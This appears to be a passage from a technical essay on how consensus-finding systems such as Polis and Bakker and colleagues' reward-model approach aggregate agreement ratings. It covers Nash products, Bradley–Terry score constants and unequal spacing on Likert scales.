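d'Aspremont and Gevers point out that Nash's solution ranks only alternatives that everybody strictly prefers to the status quo. It therefore can't be used to choose among candidates when none of them beats everybody's reference point. A designer could then keep the status quo, look for new candidates or switch to another rule, but the axioms that support the product don't determine which.

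Even when nobody is below the reference point, one person exactly at it makes the whole product zero. If answers are coded 0 to 6, a statement that 99 people strongly agree with and one strongly disagrees with has a product of 0. It loses to a statement that all 100 people rate "disagree", one step above the bottom, which has a product of 1. If every statement has at least one person at zero, they all tie, regardless of the other ratings.

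In another example, from Moulin, five people in an office choose among six music programmes, each of which suits only some of them. Two of them get no utility from a programme that doesn't suit them, and no programme suits both. The product is therefore zero for all six programmes, although Moulin ranks them by total utility and by an egalitarian rule. The theory of the product excludes such cases because it requires positive numbers, but they can still arise when a group fills in a questionnaire.

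Whether a veto is a defect depends on what the group is doing. In a negotiation, each party can refuse to sign, so an option that leaves one of them with no gain has little to recommend it. A group choosing a statement may have given nobody that power, in which case the veto comes only from how someone coded the lowest answer. If the designer wants a veto, building it in explicitly is safer. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) starts from the product and adds a separate penalty for options outside the region that all the parties find acceptable, because the product alone doesn't penalise leaving that region.

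### Do people prefer the product's compromises?

The case for the product is also partly empirical. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked which of the two rules gives compromises that people find better. They credit Kaneko and Nakamura (1979) with introducing the product as a social welfare function, a rule for ranking outcomes for a whole society.

Participants, all adults in the United States, imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of equal size. Depending on the version, the proposals reduced waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life. Each group gained 1, 51 or 101 units from each proposal. In one scenario the proposals saved the groups these amounts per visit:

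| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | **203** | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | **132,651** |

Participants chose the "best compromise". Some saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose areas corresponded to the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes corresponded to the product, or both. There were 102 participants in each condition. They gave 216 responses per condition to scenarios in which the two rules disagreed:

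| Visual aid | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random guessing would give each option a third of the choices. Support for the product was highest with the area chart, which should have helped the sum, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. Participants understood the task less well without charts. When the two rules agreed on the best proposal, only 56 of 132 responses (42%) picked it without charts, compared with 64% to 76% in the conditions with charts.

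In the scenario above, proposal three also has the highest minimum and treats the groups equally, so people could choose it without having multiplication in mind. Moore and colleagues checked this by comparing the product with the Rawlsian minimum and with a sum that subtracts a penalty for inequality. Participants preferred the product's option in both comparisons, and in the second they did so at every penalty strength where the rules disagreed. The researchers don't think people multiply in their heads, and they leave open how people reach these judgments.

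The results support applying the product to gains that have a clear zero. Saving $0 on a medical visit means the same thing however the data are coded, and the researchers kept every outcome at 1 or more to avoid the problems the product has with smaller values. Which proposal has the highest product depends on where the gains are counted from. If each group had already saved $100 and we included that amount, the products would be about 4.1 million for proposal two and 3.4 million for proposal three, and the product would favor the same proposal as the sum. Participants who prefer proposal three therefore show that they care how the new gains are distributed, which is no reason to multiply answers on an agreement scale.

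The two rules also agree most of the time. They chose different proposals in 0.8% of the possible scenarios with gains of 1, 51 or 101, and in 17% of scenarios with gains drawn at random between 1 and 101. Moore and colleagues also applied both rules to three existing datasets, where the rules disagreed in 15%, 1% and 0.7% of cases. The researchers call these ballpark figures, because the rate varies greatly with how the numbers are distributed.

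### Where consensus systems find a zero

Some recent systems for finding common ground avoid the problem by multiplying something other than ratings. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) defines a person's utility for a statement as the probability that a language model would produce it when given that person's written opinion. A utility of zero means the model would never produce the statement for that person. Since probabilities can't be negative, the product is safe to use.

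The system chooses a lottery, which gives each possible statement a chance of selection, by maximising the product of everybody's expected utility. A lottery makes vetoes less severe because a person who gets nothing from one statement can still get something from another. Suppose we could average ratings, weighting each by its statement's chance of selection. With answers coded 0 to 6, the best lottery for Joan, Karl and Lena could give A one chance in three and C two. Their average ratings would be 4, 4 and 2, with a product of 32, although A alone has a product of zero. The coding would still matter, because with answers coded 1 to 7, the best lottery between the same two statements gives A four chances in nine.

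Lotteries that maximise the Nash product also have a fairness property called the ex-ante core. A lottery is in the core if no subgroup could use its proportional share of the probability to make one of its members better off and none worse off than under that lottery. A third of the group, for example, would control a third of the probability, and the rest would go unused. Blair and Larson tested this on small artificial sets of texts while making the simulated members' preferences more and more extreme. No subgroup could improve on the lottery that maximised the product, while the choice that maximised the sum became easy to improve on.

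If Lena writes in an unusual style, the model representing her may give every candidate a tenth of the probability it otherwise would, but the lottery stays the same because the Nash product is immune to multiples. Many groups want one statement rather than a lottery, however, and for them Blair and Larson look for the text that maximizes the lowest log-probability across the members. In logarithms, Lena's factor of a tenth subtracts the same amount from all her scores, so she may now determine the minimum because of her style.

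A clear zero doesn't guarantee that probability measures agreement, either. Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. They compared these ratings with the model's probabilities, adjusted for length. The correlation rose as the model received more of each person's text, but they describe it as somewhat low even when the model had the full text.

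Polis, an online platform where participants vote on each other's comments, multiplies rates of agreement. It sorts participants into opinion groups according to their votes. As the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains, the score of a comment is the product, over all groups, of

(number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2).

Here the zero comes from counting people, so a rate of zero means that nobody in the group agrees. Leaving aside the small additions in the formula, a comment with 75% agreement in each of two groups scores about 0.56, while one with 95% in one group and 10% in the other scores about 0.1. The Computational Democracy Project intends this, so that one small group united against a comment can keep its score low and large groups can't simply have their way.

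Adding 1 to the number of agree votes and 2 to the total number of votes gives a comment without votes a rate of one half and keeps the product above zero. This weakens the veto, especially for small groups. If no one agrees in a group of 98 voters, the group's rate is 0.01, but in a group of three voters it is 0.2.

In practice, multiplying the groups' agreement rates may matter less than the decision to compare groups at all. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), which analyses four Polis datasets, scores each comment by the lower of two groups' agreement rates and finds that this score closely tracks the product. The choice of groups has a more direct effect, because each group enters the product once, whatever its size. If the software splits one camp into two groups with the same agreement rate, that rate enters twice and the camp's weight doubles. The Computational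 Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly with the groups. Polis gets a natural zero by counting people, but the weight of each person's vote depends on how the software draws the group boundaries.

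## What do the scores of a reward model trained on ratings measure?

The welfare formula in the system by Bakker and colleagues combines the reward model's scores, which are predictions based on a person's written opinion, rather than people's actual ratings. The ratings serve as training data for the reward model, and the training procedure uses only part of the information in them. Which aggregation rules suit the scores therefore depends on how the system gets from ratings to scores.

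### From ratings to pairs

Participants wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question, then rated a set of candidate statements with their opinion still on the screen. The number of statements varied between experiments. Each participant rated all the statements once in random order, then again in a new random order.

Bakker and colleagues used the repetition to find out who was paying attention. For each participant they calculated a consistency score called linearly weighted kappa:

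κ = 1 − (average gap between the person's two ratings of a statement) / (average gap expected by chance).

The score is 1 if the two sets of ratings match exactly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. In early batches, participants' scores fell into two clusters, separated at about 0.6, so the researchers dropped everyone below that value. This left 1,028 of 1,524 participants (67%) in the training data.

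The filter is more likely to remove people who use a narrow part of the scale. Suppose one person rates six statements 1, 1, 4, 4, 7 and 7, and another rates them 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. When they rate the statements again, each moves one of their lowest and one of their highest ratings one point towards the middle. Calculated from these answers alone, κ is 0.87 for the first person and 0.57 for the second, so only the first person stays in the data. There is a reason to treat them differently, since a one-point slip hides more of the second person's order of preference, but the people who remain will tend to be those who spread their answers widely.

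The researchers then turned the ratings into pairs, each recording only which of two statements the same person rated higher. The main text describes removing ties, but the appendix gives a stricter rule that also discards pairs whose ratings differ by one point. The researchers found that the stricter rule made training faster and predictions better, even on test data that included one-point differences. They ended up with 10,434 pairs from two rounds of data collection.

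This rule also keeps more pairs from people who spread their ratings widely. Someone who answers 1, 1, 4, 4, 7 and 7 supplies 12 pairs, while someone who answers 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5 supplies four. If the researchers had removed only ties, both would have supplied 12. Someone whose ratings are never more than one point apart supplies no pairs, however firmly they prefer one statement to another. The researchers train one model on all participants' pairs, so people who supply more pairs have more influence on what it learns about how opinions relate to preferences.

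For Joan, Karl and Lena, the rule keeps six pairs. Joan and Karl each prefer A to C and B to C, and Lena prefers C to both. No pair compares A with B, because each person rates those statements one point apart. A has a higher total rating than B only because of these one-point differences. A reward model would have to predict the group's preferences between A and B from the other pairs, other people's preferences and the wording of the statements.

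### What the pairs leave undetermined

For each person and candidate statement, the reward model outputs a single number, r. Training adjusts the model so that the preferred statement in each pair gets the higher number. If the person preferred statement s₁ to statement s₂, the model and its loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) are

P(s₁ over s₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

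loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂).

When two statements have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. With a gap of 1, the higher-scoring statement has a 73% chance of being preferred. The chance rises to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to estimate strengths from paired comparisons.

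Adding a constant c to every score that Lena receives on a question doesn't change the difference between two statements, because (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂, so it doesn't change the predictions or the loss either. Every pair comes from one person answering one question, so c can differ between people and between questions. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores approach the true ones only up to an added constant. Statisticians often fix the constant by convention, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does by making the scores sum to zero.

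If a neural network gives Karl a score of 3 for a statement and Lena a score of 2, this is no evidence that Karl is more satisfied with it. The network uses the same weights for everybody, so each person's constant can't be set freely. But the level of each person's scores still depends on the starting weights and the course of training, and no pair in the data can correct it.

Converting ratings into pairs also discards the size of the gap between them. A person who rates two statements 7 and 1 produces the same kind of pair as a person who rates them 7 and 5. The model may recover some of this information indirectly. If people with similar opinions nearly always agree on which statement is better when the rating gap is large, and often disagree when it is small, the model will learn a wider score gap in the first case. Even then, the scores reflect how often people prefer one statement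 to the other, and the number of points between their ratings has no separate effect.

Discarding close pairs distorts these frequencies. Suppose that, among people with a certain opinion, 60% rate one statement at least two points above another, 10% do the reverse, and the remaining 30% rate them one point apart, half in each direction. With every pair included, the first statement is rated higher 75% of the time, so the score gap is log 3, or about 1.1. Without the close pairs, it is rated higher six times out of seven, and the gap rises to log 6, or about 1.8.

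A score gap therefore measures how predictable a choice is. Rearranging the formula gives

r₁ − r₂ = log [P / (1 − P)],

so the gap is the logarithm of the odds. If everyone with a certain opinion made the same choice, the loss would keep pushing the two scores apart for as long as training continued. Bakker and colleagues stopped when the predictions on held-out data no longer improved, after about half a pass through the pairs in the first round and 0.8 of a pass in the second. The width of the gaps depends partly on that decision.

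### Free constants and the three rules

To see what the undetermined constants do to aggregation, suppose that training somehow recovered the gaps in the original ratings exactly. Joan and Karl each have scores of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C. Lena's scores could be 0, 1 and 3, but adding any constant to them would fit the pairs equally well:

| Lena's scores for A, B, C | Highest sum | Highest product | Highest minimum |
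|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | A | B | B |
| 5, 6, 8 | A | A | A |
| −4, −3, −1 | A | C | C |

The sum chooses A every time, because shifting a person's scores changes every statement's total by the same amount. The product and the minimum can each choose any of the three statements, even though all three rows predict the same preferences. In the second row, Joan and Karl have the lowest score for every statement, so the minimum picks their favourite. In the third row, Lena always has the lowest score, so the minimum picks hers. If people's constants differ by enough, the minimum, which is meant to protect the worst-off member, picks the favourite of whoever has the lowest constant.

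Negative scores create a further problem. In slides for a 2023 talk, Bakker and colleagues illustrate the selection step with scores from −10 to 10. One statement scores −10, 9 and 10 for three people and another scores 0, 3 and 5, so the first has the higher sum but the second has the higher minimum. Multiplying such scores fails in the same way as multiplying answers coded −3 to 3. Most other settings of the formula W also fail. At α = 0.5, for example, it requires the square root of each score, and −10 has no real square root.

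Neither the paper nor its appendix describes a transformation that would make the scores positive or give them a common zero before they enter the formula. The researchers may have applied one in their code, since they ran the selection with the product and with random values of α. If so, the transformation set a zero point that the ratings had not supplied.

The same difficulty affects other systems that learn from comparisons. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studies how to learn a separate reward for each party and then combine the rewards by sum, product or minimum. To show why separate rewards are needed, it describes a population in which one half values three options at 1, ½ and 0 and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If we pool everyone's comparisons, each option wins half the time against each of the others, so a single model can't identify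 the middle option as a compromise. With separate rewards, the middle option has the highest product and the highest minimum.

But this compromise depends on where each half's zero is. If we add 1 to the first half's values, they become 2, 1½ and 1, and the predicted comparisons stay the same. The products are then 0, ¾ and 1, and the minimums are 0, ½ and 1, so both rules choose the last option, which the first half likes least. Something besides the comparisons has to fix the zero, such as the way the model describes the options.

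Some engineers don't assume that Bradley–Terry scores share a scale. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on agents that write software, converts comparisons between attempts at a task into scores. Because scores from different tasks don't share a scale of quality, it subtracts each group of attempts' average score and divides by the group's spread before training. A welfare formula has to combine scores from different people, which may not share a scale either.

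### Whose preferences get wider gaps

The constants don't affect the sum, but adding the scores still requires one point to mean the same for everybody. The gaps between a person's scores measure how predictable their preferences are, so people with more predictable preferences have more influence on the total.

Suppose one camp prefers A to C and another prefers C to A. Karl's opinion is clear, and the model is 90% sure that he belongs to the first camp. Lena has written two vague sentences, and the model is only 60% sure that she belongs to the second. The gap between the scores of A and C is log 9, or 2.2, for Karl and log 1.5, or 0.4, for Lena. When the scores are added, his preference counts more than five times as much as hers, although she may feel just as strongly as he does.

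The model might be unsure about Lena for several reasons. She may change her mind between readings, or people who write similar opinions may want different things. The model may also have seen few people like her, or it may read her dialect badly. All of these narrow the gap between her scores, and the pairs can't show which one is responsible.

When the model can't tell two people apart, it also combines their preferences before the welfare formula is applied. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, explains that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to everybody's comparisons together behaves like the Borda rule, a voting method that awards points according to each option's place in people's rankings. Bakker and colleagues' model can partly separate people by their written opinions, but it blends the preferences of those whose opinions look alike.

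Predicting ratings from written opinions removes one source of distortion. When the system selects a statement for a new group, the model hasn't seen how the members use the rating scale. If Lena always answers one point higher than other people, or always chooses the end points, this can't affect her scores unless the model can infer the habit from her writing. How widely people spread their ratings matters less at this stage than it would if the formula used the ratings directly, but differences in how predictable their ratings are have a similar effect on the sum.

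### Can predictability serve as a common unit?

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using this kind of unit, the just-noticeable difference, to compare people's pleasures. Psychologists define it as the smallest increase in something, such as a weight, that a person can detect with a given probability, typically 75%. Edgeworth wrote, "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable."

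Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, defend the proposal. They start from an example by Duncan Luce, who pointed out that nobody can tell a cup of coffee from the same cup with one more grain of sugar. If indifference carried over from each cup to the next, people wouldn't care how much sugar was in their coffee. In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y only if

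u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is that person's just-noticeable difference in utility. The number of such steps between two options can be found, in principle, from the person's choices alone. If Lena can distinguish five steps between C and A and Karl can distinguish two, we have a way to compare their gaps without looking into their minds.

Argenziano and Gilboa then assume that if only one person's situation changes, society should prefer the change exactly when that person does, so a change the person can't notice shouldn't matter to society either. They prove that, for options separated by whole numbers of just-noticeable differences, society must rank them by the sum of uᵢ/δᵢ. The assumption therefore leads to both the addition and the weights, which make each noticeable step count equally for everyone. The result doesn't require comparing people's levels of utility, so it doesn't matter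 whether one person's misery is like another's.

Bradley–Terry scores fit this proposal closely. Suppose a person chooses option 1 over option 2 with probability σ((u₁ − u₂)/b), where b is the amount of noise in their judgement. Their score for an option is u/b plus a constant, and they choose the higher-scoring option 75% of the time when the scores differ by log 3, or about 1.1. If we treat this gap as the just-noticeable difference, it is the same size for everyone, so adding the scores gives each person's just-noticeable differences equal weight. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one with uncertain quality scores, under particular assumptions about their distribution.

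The proposal gives sensible answers in some cases, such as Argenziano and Gilboa's example of a parking space near a building. A disabled driver is likely to notice every extra hundred metres and every step to climb, while another driver may notice neither, so the rule gives the space to the disabled driver. In an earlier draft, *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (2016), Argenziano and Gilboa concede that this doesn't prove the ethical claim. Just-noticeable differences make comparisons between people possible, but it doesn't follow that we ought to use them.

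In Argenziano and Gilboa's wine example, two people share two bottles, one excellent and one ordinary. The rule gives the excellent bottle to a connoisseur, who notices many differences between the wines, rather than to a layperson, who notices few. But the connoisseur may have developed that taste by being able to afford good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the calculation should cover more than one period. The layperson's palate could improve with practice, so it may be worth giving them some of the good wine now to help them appreciate it later. This reply is less useful to a group that has to choose one statement today.

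For opinions, the main difficulty is that people who choose consistently don't necessarily care more. Karl seldom drives and has a simple view of speed limits, so he makes the same choice every time. Lena drives for a living and sees serious arguments on both sides, so her choice varies from one reading to the next. Karl's preferences are more predictable because he finds the question easy, so counting just-noticeable differences gives him more weight even though Lena has more at stake.

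A choice can also be predictable because of habit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses people who fall back on defaults, such as preferring concise answers or familiar formats, when they aren't paying full attention. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a default perfectly, so someone who reliably picks the shorter of two statements would appear to strongly prefer it. Bakker and colleagues found that their model predicted choices better than several simple methods, such as always picking the longest statement or the one that shared the most words with the person's opinion. The model therefore probably learned more than length or word overlap, though such habits may still contribute to its scores.

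More fundamentally, Edgeworth's unit is based on what a person can distinguish, while the reward model's score gap also depends on what the model can infer about that person. So even someone who accepts Edgeworth's theory has no reason to give Lena less weight because she wrote only two sentences. The repeated ratings give some evidence of each participant's consistency and could be used to estimate each person's noise separately, but Bakker and colleagues used them only to decide whom to exclude.

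Using predictability as a unit also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Argenziano and Gilboa mention that a healthy driver could claim that two steps are a great burden, but they set the problem aside. In a statement-writing system, a participant could write a more forceful and one-sided opinion than they hold, which may widen their score gaps and increase their influence on the total.

### Three rules, no reliable difference

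To compare two versions of the system, Bakker and colleagues used participants' raw ratings, checking which version's statement had the higher mean or minimum agreement rating in each group. They also measured how often all members at least somewhat agreed with a statement, which does not require adding ratings. On questions that divided the group, this happened in 40.8% of rounds when the statement was selected by the sum of the scores, compared with 31.9% for the same model without selection, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. Whatever their unit is, the scores seem to help the system find acceptable statements.

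Choosing a different welfare function made no such difference. The researchers generated statements with the same model, selected them by sum, product or minimum, and then used the participants' actual ratings to score each statement on all three measures. If the selection had worked as intended, the statements selected by the minimum would have had the highest minimum, and likewise for the sum and the product. None of the rules showed this advantage. In the only comparison whose confidence interval excluded chance, the statements selected by the sum had higher minimum welfare than those selected by the minimum.

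Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the sum already raises agreement among the least satisfied members, so the three rules lead to similar results. This is plausible because people who already strongly agree can't give a higher rating, and the easiest way to increase the total is often to win over those who disagree. It also fits the main experiments, where selecting by the sum improved the minimum rating.

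The free constants are another possible explanation. If one member's constant is well below the others', the minimum follows that member's preferences for every candidate, as it did for Lena in the table. Statements chosen this way could easily have a lower actual minimum than statements chosen by the sum, and the one clear difference was in that direction. The researchers' explanation accounts for the similar results but doesn't predict this reversal.

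The reversal is weak evidence, however. With nine comparisons, one could fall outside the range of chance by luck. The minimum is also more sensitive than the sum to a single bad prediction, which alone might make it perform worse. Two direct checks would be whether the lowest score in a group comes from the same member for nearly all 16 candidates, and whether subtracting each member's average score before taking the minimum improves the selected statements. If neither is true, the researchers' explanation would look stronger.

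### Training on the ratings themselves

A designer who wants to keep the levels and sizes of the ratings can train a model to predict the ratings directly. If training penalises the squared error, the best prediction is the average rating given by people whom the model can't tell apart. A prediction of 6 is then an estimate that those people's average rating is 6 on the seven-point scale, with no arbitrary constant added.

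The predictions still vary less than the ratings, which is called shrinkage. If the model explains 36% of the variance in the ratings, the standard deviation of its predictions is 60% of that of the ratings, because standard deviation is the square root of variance. Shrinkage is greater for people who are hard to predict. Suppose members of the two camps rate their preferred statement 7 and the other 1. If the model gives a 90% probability that Karl is in his camp, it predicts ratings of 6.4 and 1.6 for him. If it gives a 60% probability that Lena is in hers, it predicts 4.6 and 3.4. The gap between Karl's predicted ratings is four times as wide as the gap between Lena's, compared with more than five times under pairwise training.

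This narrowing is appropriate for the sum if the ratings themselves can meaningfully be added, because a 60% chance that Lena prefers C should count for less than certainty. The total of the predicted ratings is the expected total of the actual ratings. Bradley–Terry scores don't have this property. If five people each have a 60% chance of preferring A to C, and a sixth has a 90% chance of preferring C, the predicted ratings favour A by 1.2 points in total, because the five people's gaps add up to 6 and the sixth person's gap is 4.8. The Bradley–Terry scores favour C, because the five people's gaps add up to 2.0 and the sixth person's gap is 2.2.

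Shrinkage is more harmful if we choose the statement with the highest minimum rating. Suppose everyone in a group would rate the first statement 4. For the second, two people each independently have a 60% chance of answering 7 and a 40% chance of answering 1, and everybody else would answer 7. The lowest predicted rating for the second statement is 4.6, so we would choose it. But there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two people would answer 1, and the lowest actual rating would average only about 3.2. To protect the worst-off member, a system would need to predict the range of answers each person might give, find the minimum for each combination of answers, and then average those minimums.

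## What does one person's agreement rating measure, and are its steps equal?

Even a perfect prediction of someone's rating gives us no more information than the rating itself. We can ask what one person's rating measures before asking whether different people use the scale in the same way.

### Agreement, wording and stakes

Agreeing with a policy is separate from having something at stake in it, as the ban on smoking in the home showed, and from liking its wording. Suppose a draft statement proposes a limit of 20 miles an hour outside schools. Lena thinks this is right and answers "agree", a 6 out of 7, although she finds the paragraph muddled and would give the writing 2 out of 7. She also delivers parcels past four schools, so the limit would add 20 unpaid minutes to her working day. Her 6 doesn't reflect her dislike of the wording or the time she would lose.

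Bakker and colleagues asked participants to rate how much they agreed with each statement and how well it was written, "regardless of how much you may agree with it". They did not ask what participants stood to gain or lose.

Participants may not have kept their agreement and quality ratings separate. The researchers warn that people may use quality "as a proxy for agreement", which could give confident or authoritative writers more influence over the result. Someone who is unsure about a policy might agree with a statement because it reads well. Conversely, people might think a text is well written because they like its conclusion. This matters for the whole system because the researchers also used the quality ratings to choose training texts for the model that drafts the statements.

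One of the study's tests suggests that agreement and quality ratings measure different things. The system wrote some statements from only three or four of a group's five opinions. Members whose opinions it left out gave agreement ratings 0.47 points lower than the other members (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower, which could be chance. If people had given the same answer twice, the two gaps would have been similar.

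However, this test changes whose views a statement reflects, so it can't show whether better writing raises agreement. To test that, researchers would have to present the same position in both clear and clumsy wording. It's still unclear whether better writing raised agreement in the main results, because the full system also received more "excellent" ratings for quality than its rivals did.

### When a different spacing changes the winner

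Even if we only want to measure agreement, the labels determine only the order of the answers, but an average also depends on the distances between them.

In this example, four people who use the labels in the same way rate three new statements. The table shows the mean ratings, first with equal steps between the seven answers, then with those answers worth 1, 2, 3, 4.5, 5.5, 6 and 7. The second set of values keeps the same order and end points.

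| Statement | Ratings | Mean, equal steps | Mean, altered steps | Rated 4 or more | 5 or more | 6 or more | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7, 7, 3, 3 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 7, 7, 5, 4 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

D beats E with equal steps and loses with the altered ones. But no spacing that keeps the order can put F below E. To see why, let v₁ to v₇ be the values of the answers. The mean for any statement is then

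v₁ + Σ (vₖ − vₖ₋₁) × (share of people who answer k or higher), for k from 2 to 7.

Each step adds to a statement's mean its size times the share of people who rate the statement above that step. F has at least as many people as E past every step, so F's mean is higher whatever the sizes are. This is called stochastic dominance. Neither D nor E dominates the other, because more people rate E at 4 or above and more rate D at 6 or above. In such cases, we can reverse the order of the means by sufficiently enlarging the steps where the statement with the lower mean has more people past them.

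Several aggregation rules also agree when one statement dominates another. The sum, the product and every other setting of α in the welfare formula rank statements by the mean of some increasing function of the ratings, so they all rank a dominating statement above any statement it dominates. The minimum never ranks it lower. None of the statements A, B and C dominates another, which is why three rules could choose three different winners. The dominance test assumes that one person's 5 means the same as another's.

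*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking for dominance before comparing averages. In an invented example, 100 Marines and 100 students report how often they feel sad, from "never" to "always". The students have the higher mean, 3.62 against 2.75 on a scale of 1 to 5. But more Marines than students are always sad (30 against 20), and more are never sad (40 against 5). "Students are sadder" describes this difference poorly, and a test based on ranks instead of means doesn't fix the problem.

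Most of their paper is about judging from a sample whether dominance holds in a population. A group that has rated its own candidates is the whole population, so it can check for dominance by counting its members' ratings.

### What happens when researchers average anyway

Psychologists routinely average ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed the articles in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the answers as ordinary measurements. *Ordinal Models*, a tutorial, gives the number of articles as 68.

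Liddell and Kruschke's *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows that this practice can produce a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or reverse its direction. All three errors arise because an average rating depends on how widely opinions spread as well as on where they centre, as a graph in the paper shows.

We can reproduce the errors on a seven-point scale. Suppose opinions lie on a continuous line and follow a bell curve. People answer 1 if their opinion is below 1.5, 2 if it is between 1.5 and 2.5, and so on, up to 7 if it is above 6.5.

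| Mean opinion | Standard deviation | Average rating | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | |
| 6.0 | 2 | 5.6 | A difference where none exists |
| 6.6 | 2 | 6.0 | A real difference missed |
| 6.4 | 2 | 5.9 | The wrong order |

The bias arises because the top answer covers everything above 6.5, even though the cuts between answers are equally spaced here. When opinions spread widely, the strongest enthusiasm can't raise a rating beyond 7, while dissent still lowers the average. Near the bottom of the scale, the bias reverses and favours the statement that divides people. A system looking for common ground is likely to make these errors when it chooses between a statement that most people mildly like and one that divides them, a choice it often faces.

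Liddell and Kruschke say that averaging several ratings doesn't solve the problem. They recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the cuts together with the mean and spread of the underlying opinions. But anyone using these models has to assume a shape for the distribution of opinions, usually a bell curve, and ratings from five people are far too few to check that assumption.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, apply a similar criticism to generated text. Researchers commonly compare two text-writing systems by asking people to rate samples from each and averaging the ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that these averages capture a rater's preference between the systems only if the rater maximises expected utility. That requires complete and transitive preferences, plus two conditions on how the rater weighs probabilities. Under one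 of these, independence, mixing the same third system into both options shouldn't change which is better. This condition fails if the third system sometimes produces offensive text, because a company might then refuse to use either mixture.

A group choosing between two finished statements doesn't need Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's conditions on probabilities, since each statement is a single text, but their point about rounding still applies. Even if a rater perceives the steps as equal, the rater has to round to one of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume rounding up, so that a utility between 2 and 3 becomes a rating of 3. Suppose one system always produces texts worth 3.0 to a reader, who rates them 3. Another produces texts worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half, and the reader rates these 3 and 4. The second system gets a higher average rating than the first (3.5 against 3), even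 though its average utility is lower (2.6 against 3.0).

Rounding can change the difference between two averages by at most one point, so rounding alone can't reverse a lead of more than a point. It could reverse A's lead over B, which is a third of a point (5 against 4.67).

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's experiment is less conclusive than their proof. They asked 90 crowdworkers to judge stories by human writers and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Each crowdworker read stories for five prompts, rated them from 1 to 5, and estimated the percentage chance that one writer was better than another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, and human writers to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest.

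| First and second writer | Expected | Average estimated chance that the first is better | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model, human | Human better | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| Second smallest, smallest | First better | 68.8% | 0.64 |
| Second largest, second smallest | First better | 63.0% | 0.32 (not significant) |
| Largest, second largest | First better | 57.5% | 0.24 (not significant) |
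| Human, largest model | Tie | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The estimated chances matched all five expectations, and the ratings matched two. The ratings put every larger model ahead of the next smaller one, as expected, but did not confirm two of the expected differences. The only result that contradicted an expectation was the lower rating for human writers, where a tie was expected, and it was significant only at the 10% level. That expectation came from an earlier study, so nobody knows the true preference.

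Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say the tests had nearly perfect statistical power at the observed effect sizes. That is hard to reconcile with the two non-significant results, because such tests should have detected those effects. People also answered questions about individual stories under one method and about writers under the other. The experiment is a reason to ask for comparisons directly, but it can't show that rounding or unequal steps caused the mismatch.

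### How unequal are the steps?

All these errors are possible, but they matter less if people space the answers almost evenly. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, a working paper by two economists, tried to measure the spacing. They summarise it in an index,

C = √(variance of the step sizes / largest possible variance),

which is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step takes up the whole scale. The altered steps that put E ahead of D have a C of about 0.13.

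They recruited 1,268 adults in the UK and estimated C for a scale from 0 to 10 in four ways:

- Half the participants answered a standard question about satisfaction with their lives. The other half were told to treat the steps as equal. Comparing the two sets of answers gave a C of 0.105.
- Participants rated their own height from "extremely short" to "extremely tall" and later gave it in feet and inches, for a C of 0.111.
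- The same exercise with weight gave 0.151.
- Participants used sliders to show how far apart they thought the answers were. This gave an average of 0.105, and 42% of them said their steps were equal.

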